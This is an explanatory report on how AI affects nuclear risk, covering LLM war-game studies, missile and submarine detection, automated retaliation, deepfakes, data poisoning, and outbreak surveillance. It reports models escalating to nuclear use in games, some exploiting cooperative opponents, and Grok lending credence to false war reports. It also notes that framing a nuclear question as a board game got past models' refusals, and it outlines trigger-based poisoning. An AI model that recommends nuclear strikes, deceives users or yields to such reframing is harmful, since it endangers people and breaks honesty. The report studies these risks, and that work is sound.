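Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Payne emphasises the models' dispositions, which training can shape. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Payne thinks this training may have taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but only up to a threshold that a deadline can push it past.

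Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say Payne's hypothesis explains why human feedback makes models escalate, though Payne uses it mainly to explain GPT-5.2's restraint. They themselves attribute escalation to the text that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and far less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings. A model trained on public documents would therefore mostly learn the exaggerated position.

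In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of the game leads AI players to escalate. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and could make any move. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third version, the analysts gave Red an explicit goal, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

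They ran each version only a few times. Their game differed from Payne's in leaving the goals open and offering no menu of options, and they say they cannot tell which difference mattered. One of their results fits the training-text explanation. In a set of Napoleonic games, the AI player for France always invaded Russia in 1812, as Napoleon did, whatever the situation in the game.

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and the two experiments with single decisions, which allows a rough comparison:

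| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A nuclear-armed rival, up to 40 turns | Tactical level or above on 1 of 6 sides |
| Payne, deadline | A nuclear-armed rival, 12 to 20 turns | Tactical level or above on 8 of 8 sides |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice decision for a real country | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | The last round against a rival that could not retaliate | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the version |

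The measures differ, but the results vary too widely to be explained by a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons. This variation supports League and Dawson's suspicion that the design of the game matters a lot. The model also matters. When Alpha was already winning in Touchent's experiment, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none. Most plausibly, a game can make a nuclear strike more or less attractive, and models differ in how readily they respond.

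League and Dawson propose a better test, which would use one version of one model in one scenario and vary separately whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu. They think this would take only a few hundred runs. The test could show which features of a game cause escalation, but little about the role of the training text, because that would stay the same throughout.

### Advice to a real leader

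These experiments cannot show whether a model would give a leader more dangerous advice than a human adviser would. Neither Payne nor Touchent tested people. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts disagree so much that the comparison would have required a wide range of them. Lamparth and colleagues included experts, but their game had no nuclear options. Panda and Reddie add that games between models offer little insight into how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would unfold.

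If the game itself caused these results, that is not very reassuring, because a real crisis would share some of its features. Staff would probably tell the model their leaders' goals, and launch on warning would impose a deadline of minutes. A staff officer who asked how to prevail before the missiles landed would give the model both the goal that preceded nuclear use in League and Dawson's game and the time pressure that seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour.

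Models cannot be relied on to refuse to give this advice. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, would not answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. But Jensen and colleagues told each model that it was an adviser on nuclear decision-making and got very few refusals. A recommendation to strike does not itself launch a weapon, and the evidence on how often people follow a machine's advice comes from much simpler tasks.

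The models in these experiments are also out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger replacements for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and the Gemini 3 models, and the models from 2024 are several generations old. Some of the behavior may persist in newer models. Payne sees parallels with an earlier study of repeated games in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or exploit the other. In that study, older Gemini models ruthlessly exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it left them much worse off.

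Jensen and colleagues say their results apply only to the model versions they tested. They want governments to test the complete system they intend to use, with its actual instructions, documents and tools. A useful test would repeat each question many times, with different goals, deadlines and languages, because a model that passes with one wording may recommend a nuclear strike with another.

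## How AI could push states towards launching sooner

AI could also make a nuclear strike more likely even if leaders don't use it for advice. Nuclear-armed states deter attacks largely by being able to strike back after one, so many of them hide some of their missiles on submarines or truck-mounted launchers. If leaders believe a rival's AI can find those missiles, they have a reason to launch them before the rival can destroy them.

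### Why a state might launch earlier

Suppose a country buys more satellites and drones and trains software to search their images for missile launchers. Its rival can't test that software and has to guess how well it works. If the rival fears that it works well, it can disperse its launchers from their bases early in a crisis, before anyone attacks. It can also let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, which is called pre-delegation, or adopt launch on warning.

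Each of these measures protects the second strike but adds a risk. Analysts on the other side may notice launchers leaving their bases and conclude that an attack is coming. Pre-delegation increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake, and launch on warning makes false alarms far more dangerous.

A simple model shows why the fear matters. Let *q* be the probability, in a leader's mind, that a warning is real, and *s* the share of the country's weapons that the leader expects to survive an attack. Let *L* be the cost of launching by mistake and *R* the cost of losing the whole ability to retaliate. Waiting has an expected cost of *q*(1 − *s*)*R*, and launching has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*, so launching looks better when:

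*q* > *L* ÷ [*L* + (1 − *s*)*R*]

If a mistaken launch would be as bad as losing the weapons, a leader who expects 90% of them to survive would launch only if at least 91% sure of the attack. A leader who expects 10% to survive would need to be only 53% sure. Leaders who think a mistaken launch is much worse than losing their weapons would need to be surer, but the threshold still falls as *s* falls. Because *s* is what the leader believes, a leader who wrongly thinks the rival can find every weapon has the same threshold as one who is right.

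In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) think others are more likely to believe that automation helps a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces than automation is to actually help. They expect the states most worried about their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack to accept the riskiest automation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) adds that AI could have a similar effect through conventional war. If AI speeds up such a war so much that a country could lose before its leaders have time to think, they may pre-delegate launch authority or adopt launch on warning even though no rival has located their missiles.

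### Finding missiles on land

Satellite images have become much better and cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) notes that the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s cost $200 million each and showed details about 10 metres across, while today's SkySats cost less than $5 million and show details of half a metre. The 21 SkySats can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and their owner, Planet, plans to raise this to up to 30. No team of analysts could look at so many images, so software is essential for searching them.

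Six visits a day leave an average gap of four hours. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 160 kilometres away by the next image. With 30 visits a day, the gap would be 48 minutes and the distance 32 kilometres. Even if the attacker received an image instantly, an intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the launcher could move 20 kilometres in that time. Roads limit where it can go, but tunnels, forests, cloud and decoys help to hide it.

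Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night. *Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), an MIT doctoral thesis, simulated radar constellations searching for mobile launchers and modelled attacks based on real nuclear forces. Tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat the system. Satellites are getting cheaper, so price is a weaker obstacle than it was in 2021, and the countermeasures are a better reason to doubt that such a system would work.

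Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, likewise questioned whether a proposed American radar system could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles. But Li did not think the missiles were certain to survive, because the United States had so many warheads. An attacker who knows only roughly where a launcher is can fire several weapons at the area. Vaddi, a former US official interviewed by ChinaTalk, says the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to hit a launcher hidden in a forest if its information about the launcher was out of date. Conventional drones already circling nearby could strike sooner, shortening the delay that protects the launcher.

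To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to find every launcher, or nearly every one. If the attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding each of 20 launchers, the chance of finding them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the attacker would miss two on average.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 20 | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
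| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The attacker must also hit what it finds. If it has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher it finds, its chance of destroying all 20 falls to about 1.5%.

The assumption that each launcher is found independently favours the defender, though. If the attacker had broken into the network that tells the launchers where to go, it might find all of them or none, and the chance of finding them all could be close to 90%. The defender would not know which calculation applied. Even a 12% chance could trouble both sides. The attacker would face an 88% chance of retaliation and probably hold back, but the defender might still find a 12% chance of losing all its launchers intolerable.

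Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could overturn the long-standing assumption that enough weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Horowitz is more sceptical, because an attacker would have to track launchers across a large country simultaneously, pass their positions to its weapons and strike before the launchers moved, while the defender tried to hide them. This objection would be weaker if AI, batteries and communications advanced faster than most experts expect.

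### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find because light and radar barely penetrate seawater. Navies mostly listen for them, but a quiet submarine is hard to pick out among the sounds of waves, ships and animals. Machine learning could help because it is good at finding faint patterns in noisy data. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to build ocean datasets and train software to track submarines better than people can.

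Sensors would work best at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But following a submarine for weeks is much harder than detecting it as it passes. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and cannot easily send data through water. Horowitz thinks that even watching the chokepoints would require advances in power and miniaturisation, because it would take so many sensors.

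The two former officials on ChinaTalk disagree about how long submarines will be able to hide. Vaddi does not think transparent oceans are close, and expects AI to help submarines hide as well as help find them. McGuire thinks it will become infeasible to hide something hundreds of feet long, and would not bet on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Neither estimates a detection rate, and any navy that had a good estimate would keep it secret. The United States expects to use the submarines it is building for decades, so it has to plan for the possibility that they will become easy to find, even if Vaddi is right today. Vaddi thinks a 10% increase in the risk to submarines could be enough to change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

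### Disabling missiles before launch

Some military planners want to stop missiles before they take off. They call this "left of launch", after its position on a timeline. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted cheaper alternatives to shooting missiles down. A 2019 American review of missile defence included attacks on missiles before launch, along with interceptors and protection for likely targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

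To disable an adversary's missiles at short notice, a military has to locate the launchers, study their communications and perhaps plant malicious code in advance. Most of this preparation looks the same whether the military plans to act only in an emergency or to attack unprovoked. If the other side finds the code during a crisis, it cannot tell which was planned, and it may decide to launch while its missiles still work.

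In war games with officers, officials and academics, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues found that many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*).

Left-of-launch operations also depend on predicting that a launch is coming. The New Republic reports that software from the company Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. Without knowing what those predictions were about, we can't tell much about how well the software would predict nuclear launches. Rhombus also says its software helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that some movements at Pakistani bases were not the nuclear preparations they resembled. If so, surveillance of nuclear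 forces can also reassure a rival, at least when it shows that no nuclear preparations are under way.

### How players respond to a rival's AI

In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, to test how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects decisions. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power called Green, whose rival, Purple, had a dispute with one of Green's allies. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how much AI Purple used, and the other knew only that Purple used AI. Purple's moves were fixed in advance and became more aggressive over three rounds, ending with conventional attacks on Green's airfields, intelligence satellites and early-warning radars.

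The two groups did not differ significantly in the overall force of their first response or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the first round, the group that knew how Purple used AI chose the mildest options 10 times, compared with 4 times for the uninformed group, which used more mid-level moves to probe Purple's abilities. The clearest difference came in the last round, when the uninformed group chose a significantly stronger conventional response. Some of its players argued that they had to escalate to de-escalate.

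CSIS's conclusion that these results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory is too strong, because a game with 29 players could easily miss a moderate effect. Purple had AI in both versions, so the game could not compare a crisis with AI to one without it. More importantly, the game gave both countries a secure second strike, so players had no reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate, a fear that might push a real government towards launching early. The game does suggest that knowing little about a rival's AI can lead experienced people to use more force, even when their own nuclear weapons are safe.

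The players also recommended more surveillance to understand Purple's systems, even though they recognised that Purple might misread it.

### Perimetr and the case for an American version

The Soviet Union developed Perimetr, also known as Dead Hand, because it feared losing its leaders. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who still had to act. Horowitz writes that in most accounts the system would also fire rockets that broadcast the launch order, but experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

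Perimetr therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the launch decision to a human officer. That officer would have faced a very different situation from Petrov, who had a doubtful report from a new satellite system and time to wait for radar. The officer in the bunker would have had signs of explosions and no word from Moscow. Perimetr guarded against a false missile warning, but if the sensors and communications had both failed, it relied on the officer refusing to launch.

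Like Soviet leaders, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated the power to launch in various circumstances. McGuire argues that the United States has less need for an automated system because it trusts its officers to carry out an order, whereas Russian leaders do not fully trust theirs.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones were leaving too little time to respond, so an enemy might destroy the command system before the president could give an order. But a system that had to act before then could not wait for explosions, as Perimetr did. It would have to act on warning data, including any false alarms, with no one to question them.

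Defenders of automated retaliation reply that if leaders are confident it will follow even if they die, they don't need to fire within minutes of a warning. In terms of the model above, the system raises *s*, so leaders can wait for more evidence. An attacker also has less to gain from killing them. This argument works for a system like Perimetr, which responds to explosions, but much less well for one that responds to warnings.

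A country can also protect its ability to retaliate without automation, by building more submarines or replacing a few vulnerable communications satellites with hundreds of small ones. Fetter and Sankaran think the small satellites would make nuclear command harder to destroy. Horowitz expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with AI, and suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted by automation. Autocratic leaders may also favor automation because they fear that their soldiers will disobey. These are predictions, and there is little evidence yet from how these states have used AI.

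### Threatening to let a machine decide

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz start from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, a leader who hands a launch decision to a computer may seem more likely to carry out a threat even when doing so would be irrational.

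They tested this with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants first read a version with no explicit nuclear threat. They then read that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them, with either President Vladimir Putin or an AI system controlling the launch. In both versions of the threat, British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real. Participants estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should defy the threat.

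The researchers ran the experiment on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Each member of the public read one of the two explicit threats, while the MPs read both. The later versions dropped a sentence stressing whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the difference between the threats less obvious.

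Making the threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first survey, the share of people who thought nuclear use was likely if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying Russia fell from 54% to 45%. The effect of adding a machine was less consistent:

| Automated threat compared with Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
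| More reluctance to defy Russia | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% under either explicit threat, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. Since each MP read both versions, some may also have felt they ought to answer them differently.

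Such a system seems to give a leader little extra leverage. Compared with the vague threat, the automated threat raised MPs' opposition to defying Russia by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. The explicit threat under Putin's control raised it by 0.39 points, about 70% as much. Participants also knew that the system was switched on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff.

Compared with the vague warning, explicit nuclear threats also made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen this backlash. A leader who had already decided to make an explicit threat might therefore see little extra political downside in automating it, although the risk of an accidental launch would remain.

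## False information and corrupted data during a nuclear crisis

Participants in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Russia's threat. In a real crisis, leaders may have to respond to a threat, a video or a radar track before anyone can confirm whether it is genuine. Someone could show leaders or the public a fabricated recording, feed false signals to a sensor, or corrupt the data that an AI system learns from or consults. The military can protect its own sensors and software, but it has little control over what a president watches on a phone. Lin's *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes an adversary's interference with nuclear command from its attempts to expose decision-makers to disinformation.

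### Fakes in two wars

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put false messages in President Volodymyr Zelensky's name on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, urging Ukrainians to give up their weapons. In a video about a minute long, a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of Zelensky repeated the appeal. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), the file's metadata showed that it was created two hours before it appeared on the messaging app Telegram.

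Zelensky posted a denial within minutes of the station reporting the hack, according to an account quoted by Mind Matters (2022). Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reports that Ukrainian officials had been warning of such videos for weeks and that viewers noticed the accent was wrong. Versions of the video drew hundreds of thousands of views but got little traction, according to KHOU, an American television station. There is no sign that any Ukrainian official or military unit acted on the video.

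The Kremlin took hours to deny a fake address by President Vladimir Putin broadcast on 5 June 2023, according to RFE/RL. The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) reports that radio stations in three regions near Ukraine played a voice like Putin's announcing a Ukrainian attack, an evacuation and full mobilisation. The address also ran on television, according to Semafor. The broadcaster Mir said the hack lasted around 40 minutes, NDTV reports. Some people left the border area around that time, but DW links those evacuations to the fighting there. No official is known to have acted on the fake address.

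The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a harder test, because both countries have nuclear weapons and there were far more false reports. One fact-checker had examined about 70 different false posts by the end of the first day, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*. Indian television channels falsely reported that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. Deepfakes showed Pakistan's prime minister admitting defeat and India's prime minister apologising.

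On 8 May 2025, a deepfake video showed Pakistan's chief military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that four Indian news outlets reported the admission as real and later deleted or rewrote their stories. BOOM, another fact-checking site, exposed the fake early in the afternoon of 9 May in Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025).

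On 15 May, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the British newspaper The Daily Telegraph had called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". He was citing a fake front page that misspelled "Air Force" as "Aur Force", according to Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. A Pakistani newspaper corrected him within hours, OdishaBytes reports, but the image had already been circulating for five days. The fighting had stopped before Dar spoke, and he used the fake to boast rather than to justify an attack. Still, it had reached the foreign minister of a nuclear-armed country without anyone checking it against the real newspaper.

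The most dangerous rumour may not have involved AI. After Indian channels speculated about a strike on Pakistani nuclear installations, a forged government bulletin reported a radiation leak. *Fake Letter Claims Radiation Leak In Pakistan* (Alphonso, 2025) exposed the forgery on 13 May. The next day, according to Factly, someone asked the US State Department whether it had sent a team to Pakistan. On 15 May the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak, according to Soch Fact Check. Although two days is quick for an international agency, leaders who feared a nuclear attack would have had less time than that.

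### Could a deepfake mislead a president?

In the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) argues that a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an attack is under way. President Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Officials checking a missile warning also look at social media and foreign news for context, so a fake could affect their assessment. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. If a president were considering launch on warning, a fake that made a Russian missile test look like the start of an attack might trigger a strike even if the president believed it for only a few minutes.

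A partial test came less than three months later, during the war with Iran, when Trump saw a video of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. He phoned his generals to ask about it and learned that it was fake, according to *Trump fooled by fake AI video* (Stone, 2026). American officials had said on 1 March that no Iranian missile had come close to the ship. *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire* (Duke, 2026) traced one such clip to a video game, though Trump may have seen a different one.

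Dumbacher was right that a president could take a fake seriously. But Trump checked with his generals, who could easily answer because the navy knows whether one of its ships is burning. A fabricated recording of a rival leader ordering an attack would be much harder for them to refute. They might need hours of intelligence work to establish what the rival intended, and even then might not be sure.

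Trump also made the opposite mistake when he denied that Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" existed, although Reuters had verified images that appeared to show such boats attacking two fuel tankers (Al-Monitor, 2026). Once people know that video can be fake, they can more easily dismiss real video, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. In a nuclear crisis, a leader might dismiss real evidence that a rival was standing down.

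Missile-warning procedures protect against deepfakes better than a phone call does. A deepfake cannot by itself satisfy the two-sensor rule because it produces no heat for a satellite to detect and no radar echo. Someone imitating the president's voice also could not order a launch without the codes. Hays notes that Congress has also declared that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities.

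A fake could still make a false alarm more believable. In the earlier example of a single sensor in peacetime, an alarm had a 0.1% chance of being real. If a convincing fake raises leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack that day from one in a million to one in 10,000, the same alarm will seem 9% likely to be real. With two independent sensors, the fake raises the apparent likelihood from about 50% to 99%. The fake and the false alarm would have to coincide, which is unlikely on a quiet day but more likely in a crisis, when people produce more fakes and military activity creates more opportunities for false alarms.

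The president can also order a first strike without any warning from sensors. The main protection in that case is that advisers check the facts and the president believes the advisers. Dumbacher fears that leaders may trust what they see themselves or on their devices over an intelligence assessment. He suggests requiring time for intelligence officers to validate the information behind a first-strike order.

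Calling the supposed source directly is not always a reliable check either. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna held video calls with someone they took for the mayor of Kyiv, until odd questions made them suspicious. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the comedians probably reused clips of an old interview or altered the lip movements. The mayors had no agreed way of confirming who was calling, whereas the participants in a nuclear conference use secure lines and follow a script.

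These checks don't help if a government knows its own story is false. In October 2022, Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to detonate a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, a scholar cited in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance. In her account, he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from southern Kherson. The danger was that other governments would believe the threat or that Russia would carry it out.

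### False signals and corrupted training data

An adversary can make a warning system show false information by sending its sensors a fake signal or by changing a reading before it reaches the screen. The faulty chip at NORAD changed readings by accident in 1980. Hays writes that replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems creates new vulnerabilities to hacking and to interference with radio signals. To defeat the two-sensor rule, an attacker would have to make the satellites and the radars report the same missiles in plausible places at plausible times. Corrupting a program that combines their data could be easier, because the attacker would only have to tamper with one system.

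A state has little reason to convince a nuclear-armed rival that it is under attack, since the rival might retaliate. It has more reason to hide a real attack, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing the system. A terrorist group might want to fake an attack to provoke a war between two countries. None of the four historical false alarms described earlier involved deliberate deception, so they are weak evidence of how well officers would recognise it.

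Data poisoning takes place long before a crisis. An attacker alters the examples from which a model learns so that it later makes a particular mistake, sometimes only when a rare feature, called a trigger, is present. If the trigger never occurs in the test data, testing will not reveal the sabotage, even after 30,000 trials without an error. The military therefore also has to control who can change the training data and keep a record of each change.

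A rival decides how its missiles fly in tests, so it supplies some of the data that a warning model would learn from. It could in principle mislead the model through those test flights, without hacking anything. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that China has recently used war games to prepare for battles in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other side's AI perceives. According to the article, making AI resist manipulated inputs has historically been very difficult.

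A well-trained model can still give a wrong answer if it uses bad information. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to check reports that Indian forces had entered Pakistan or destroyed the port of Karachi. Fact-checker Uzair Rizvi told the Reuters Institute that Grok frequently gave invented or outdated answers that made the false reports seem credible. The Indian government had also ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts, including those of credible news outlets.

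Software that combines sources can also mistake copies of one false report for independent confirmation. Suppose each report of an attack is twice as likely to appear if the attack is real. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and turn odds of one to 1,000 into roughly even odds. If all ten copy a single report, they should only double the odds, to one to 500. A system that counts each copy separately would therefore be badly overconfident, and an adversary with AI can produce hundreds of reworded copies with little effort.

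### Satellites with civilian and nuclear users

An attack can also mislead a government even when its sensors are working and nobody has faked any data. Hays says that NC3 modernisation has to fit with an evolving "hybrid" arrangement of military and commercial satellites. Suppose one commercial satellite carries internet traffic, orders to conventional forces and part of a country's nuclear communications. An enemy might disable it to cut off the conventional forces, perhaps without knowing about the nuclear traffic. The country that loses it cannot tell from the loss alone whether the enemy wanted to win a conventional battle or to prevent nuclear retaliation. At first it may not even know whether an attack or a technical fault caused the loss.

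In an example with invented numbers, a government fighting a conventional war thinks there is a 1% chance that its enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. An enemy preparing one would attack the satellite 90% of the time.

| What the satellite carries | Chance that an enemy fighting only a conventional war attacks it | Chance of a nuclear strike, once the enemy has attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Only nuclear traffic | 1% | 48% |
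| Civilian, conventional and nuclear traffic | 50% | 1.8% |

The attack on the shared satellite is weak evidence of a coming nuclear strike, so a calm government should not infer much from it. But that government has lost some of its ability to send nuclear orders, which gives its leaders more reason to launch early even though a nuclear attack has become only slightly more likely. The enemy is also more likely to attack a shared satellite because it has conventional reasons to do so.

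Spreading the traffic over hundreds of satellites would make losing any one of them less serious, but it would also give more satellites a nuclear role. The same problem applies to the other non-nuclear systems that Shanahan describes as linked to NC3, since an enemy that attacked one might not know it had affected the nuclear system.

### Detecting faulty sensors and fabricated media

Software could look for faulty sensors by comparing each sensor's readings with its past readings and with those of nearby sensors. If one satellite reports a launch that two others should also have detected but didn't, the software could flag a probable fault. But a real attack would also look unusual, so it would be safer for the software to prompt a check than to delete the reading. No error rates are public for this or other AI tools for missile warning.

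The evidence on media detectors is also thin. Alt News checked the video of the Pakistani spokesman with Hive Moderation, a detection tool that rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-generated but the picture only 3%. The footage came from a real press conference in December 2024, so a tool that examined only the picture would probably have judged the video real. Soch Fact Check reports that a second tool also flagged the audio. These scores don't show how often the tools are wrong. Measuring that would require testing them on many recordings known to be real or fake, including new kinds of fakes that were not in their training data.

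As with missile alarms, the share of a detector's warnings that are correct depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fake recordings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If one recording in 100 is fake, only 16% of the flagged recordings will be fake. If half of all recordings are fake, 95% of the flagged ones will be.

Teaching people to spot fakes has a similar drawback. Twomey and colleagues cite an experiment in which training made people better at recognising deepfakes but reduced their ability to identify real media by 9%. Their own analysis of 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine found that much of the misinformation came from people calling real media fake. After the Minab school strike, Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated image of a child's bloody backpack, and some people dismissed a real photograph of the burial site as fabricated,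 according to Tuquero (2026).

Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues for institutional rather than digital safeguards against deepfakes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, already labels reports that contain machine-generated content. Such labels help if they stay attached as the information moves up to the president. Knowing who published a recording also helps, but it does not prove the recording is real. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video with AI-generated audio in which he appeared to speak Farsi.

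The best way to check a report is often to look for evidence of the event itself. When the state-controlled Tehran Times published an AI-generated image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, the US military did not need to analyse the image because it could check whether the radar still worked. A government without access to the radar would have had to find satellite pictures or rely on the American account.

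## Detecting and forecasting outbreaks

Health officials who hear of a possible outbreak usually have days to look for evidence of it. But somebody has to notice it first, and an epidemic starts with a few patients whose symptoms look ordinary. Software can search for early signs in far more text and data than people could read. It can also forecast how many people will fall ill in the coming weeks, with mixed results so far.

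### From a news story to a confirmed outbreak

Some surveillance software works with counts, such as the number of pneumonia patients at a clinic each week. It compares the latest count with what it would expect for that place and season, often with a score like this:

*z* = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

If a hospital normally sees 20 pneumonia patients a week, with a standard deviation of 5, a week with 35 patients is three standard deviations above normal. If the counts follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a count that high about once in 740 weeks. A system that checks 10,000 such counts a week and flags any that high would raise about 13 or 14 false alarms each week.

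Laboratories can also measure how much of a virus is in sewage, a measure that doesn't depend on who visits a doctor. Rain can dilute the samples, though, and the usual tests only find viruses the laboratory is looking for. Genetic sequencing can reveal an unknown virus, because software can compare the genetic material in a sample with known genomes and find its closest relatives. Sequencing gave one of the earliest signs of COVID-19. On 24 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who wasn't responding to treatment. Screening such samples pointed to a new coronavirus similar to SARS, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), an official review of the world's response.

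Other software monitors the news. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a platform that gathers articles, official web pages and social media posts in many languages from more than 13,000 sources, according to Togami, Griffith and colleagues (2022) in *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In October 2025, WHO launched a new version with additional AI functions, and more than 110 countries use the platform, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*.

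People then decide what the software's findings mean. In *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023), WHO staff illustrate the process with an imaginary news story about deaths from fever and diarrhoea. An analyst suspects cholera, compares the story with other reports and past outbreaks, and consults WHO's cholera experts. WHO's office in the country confirms the outbreak with the health ministry the next day. Staff then spend two or three days on a detailed risk assessment, during which they decide to inform other governments.

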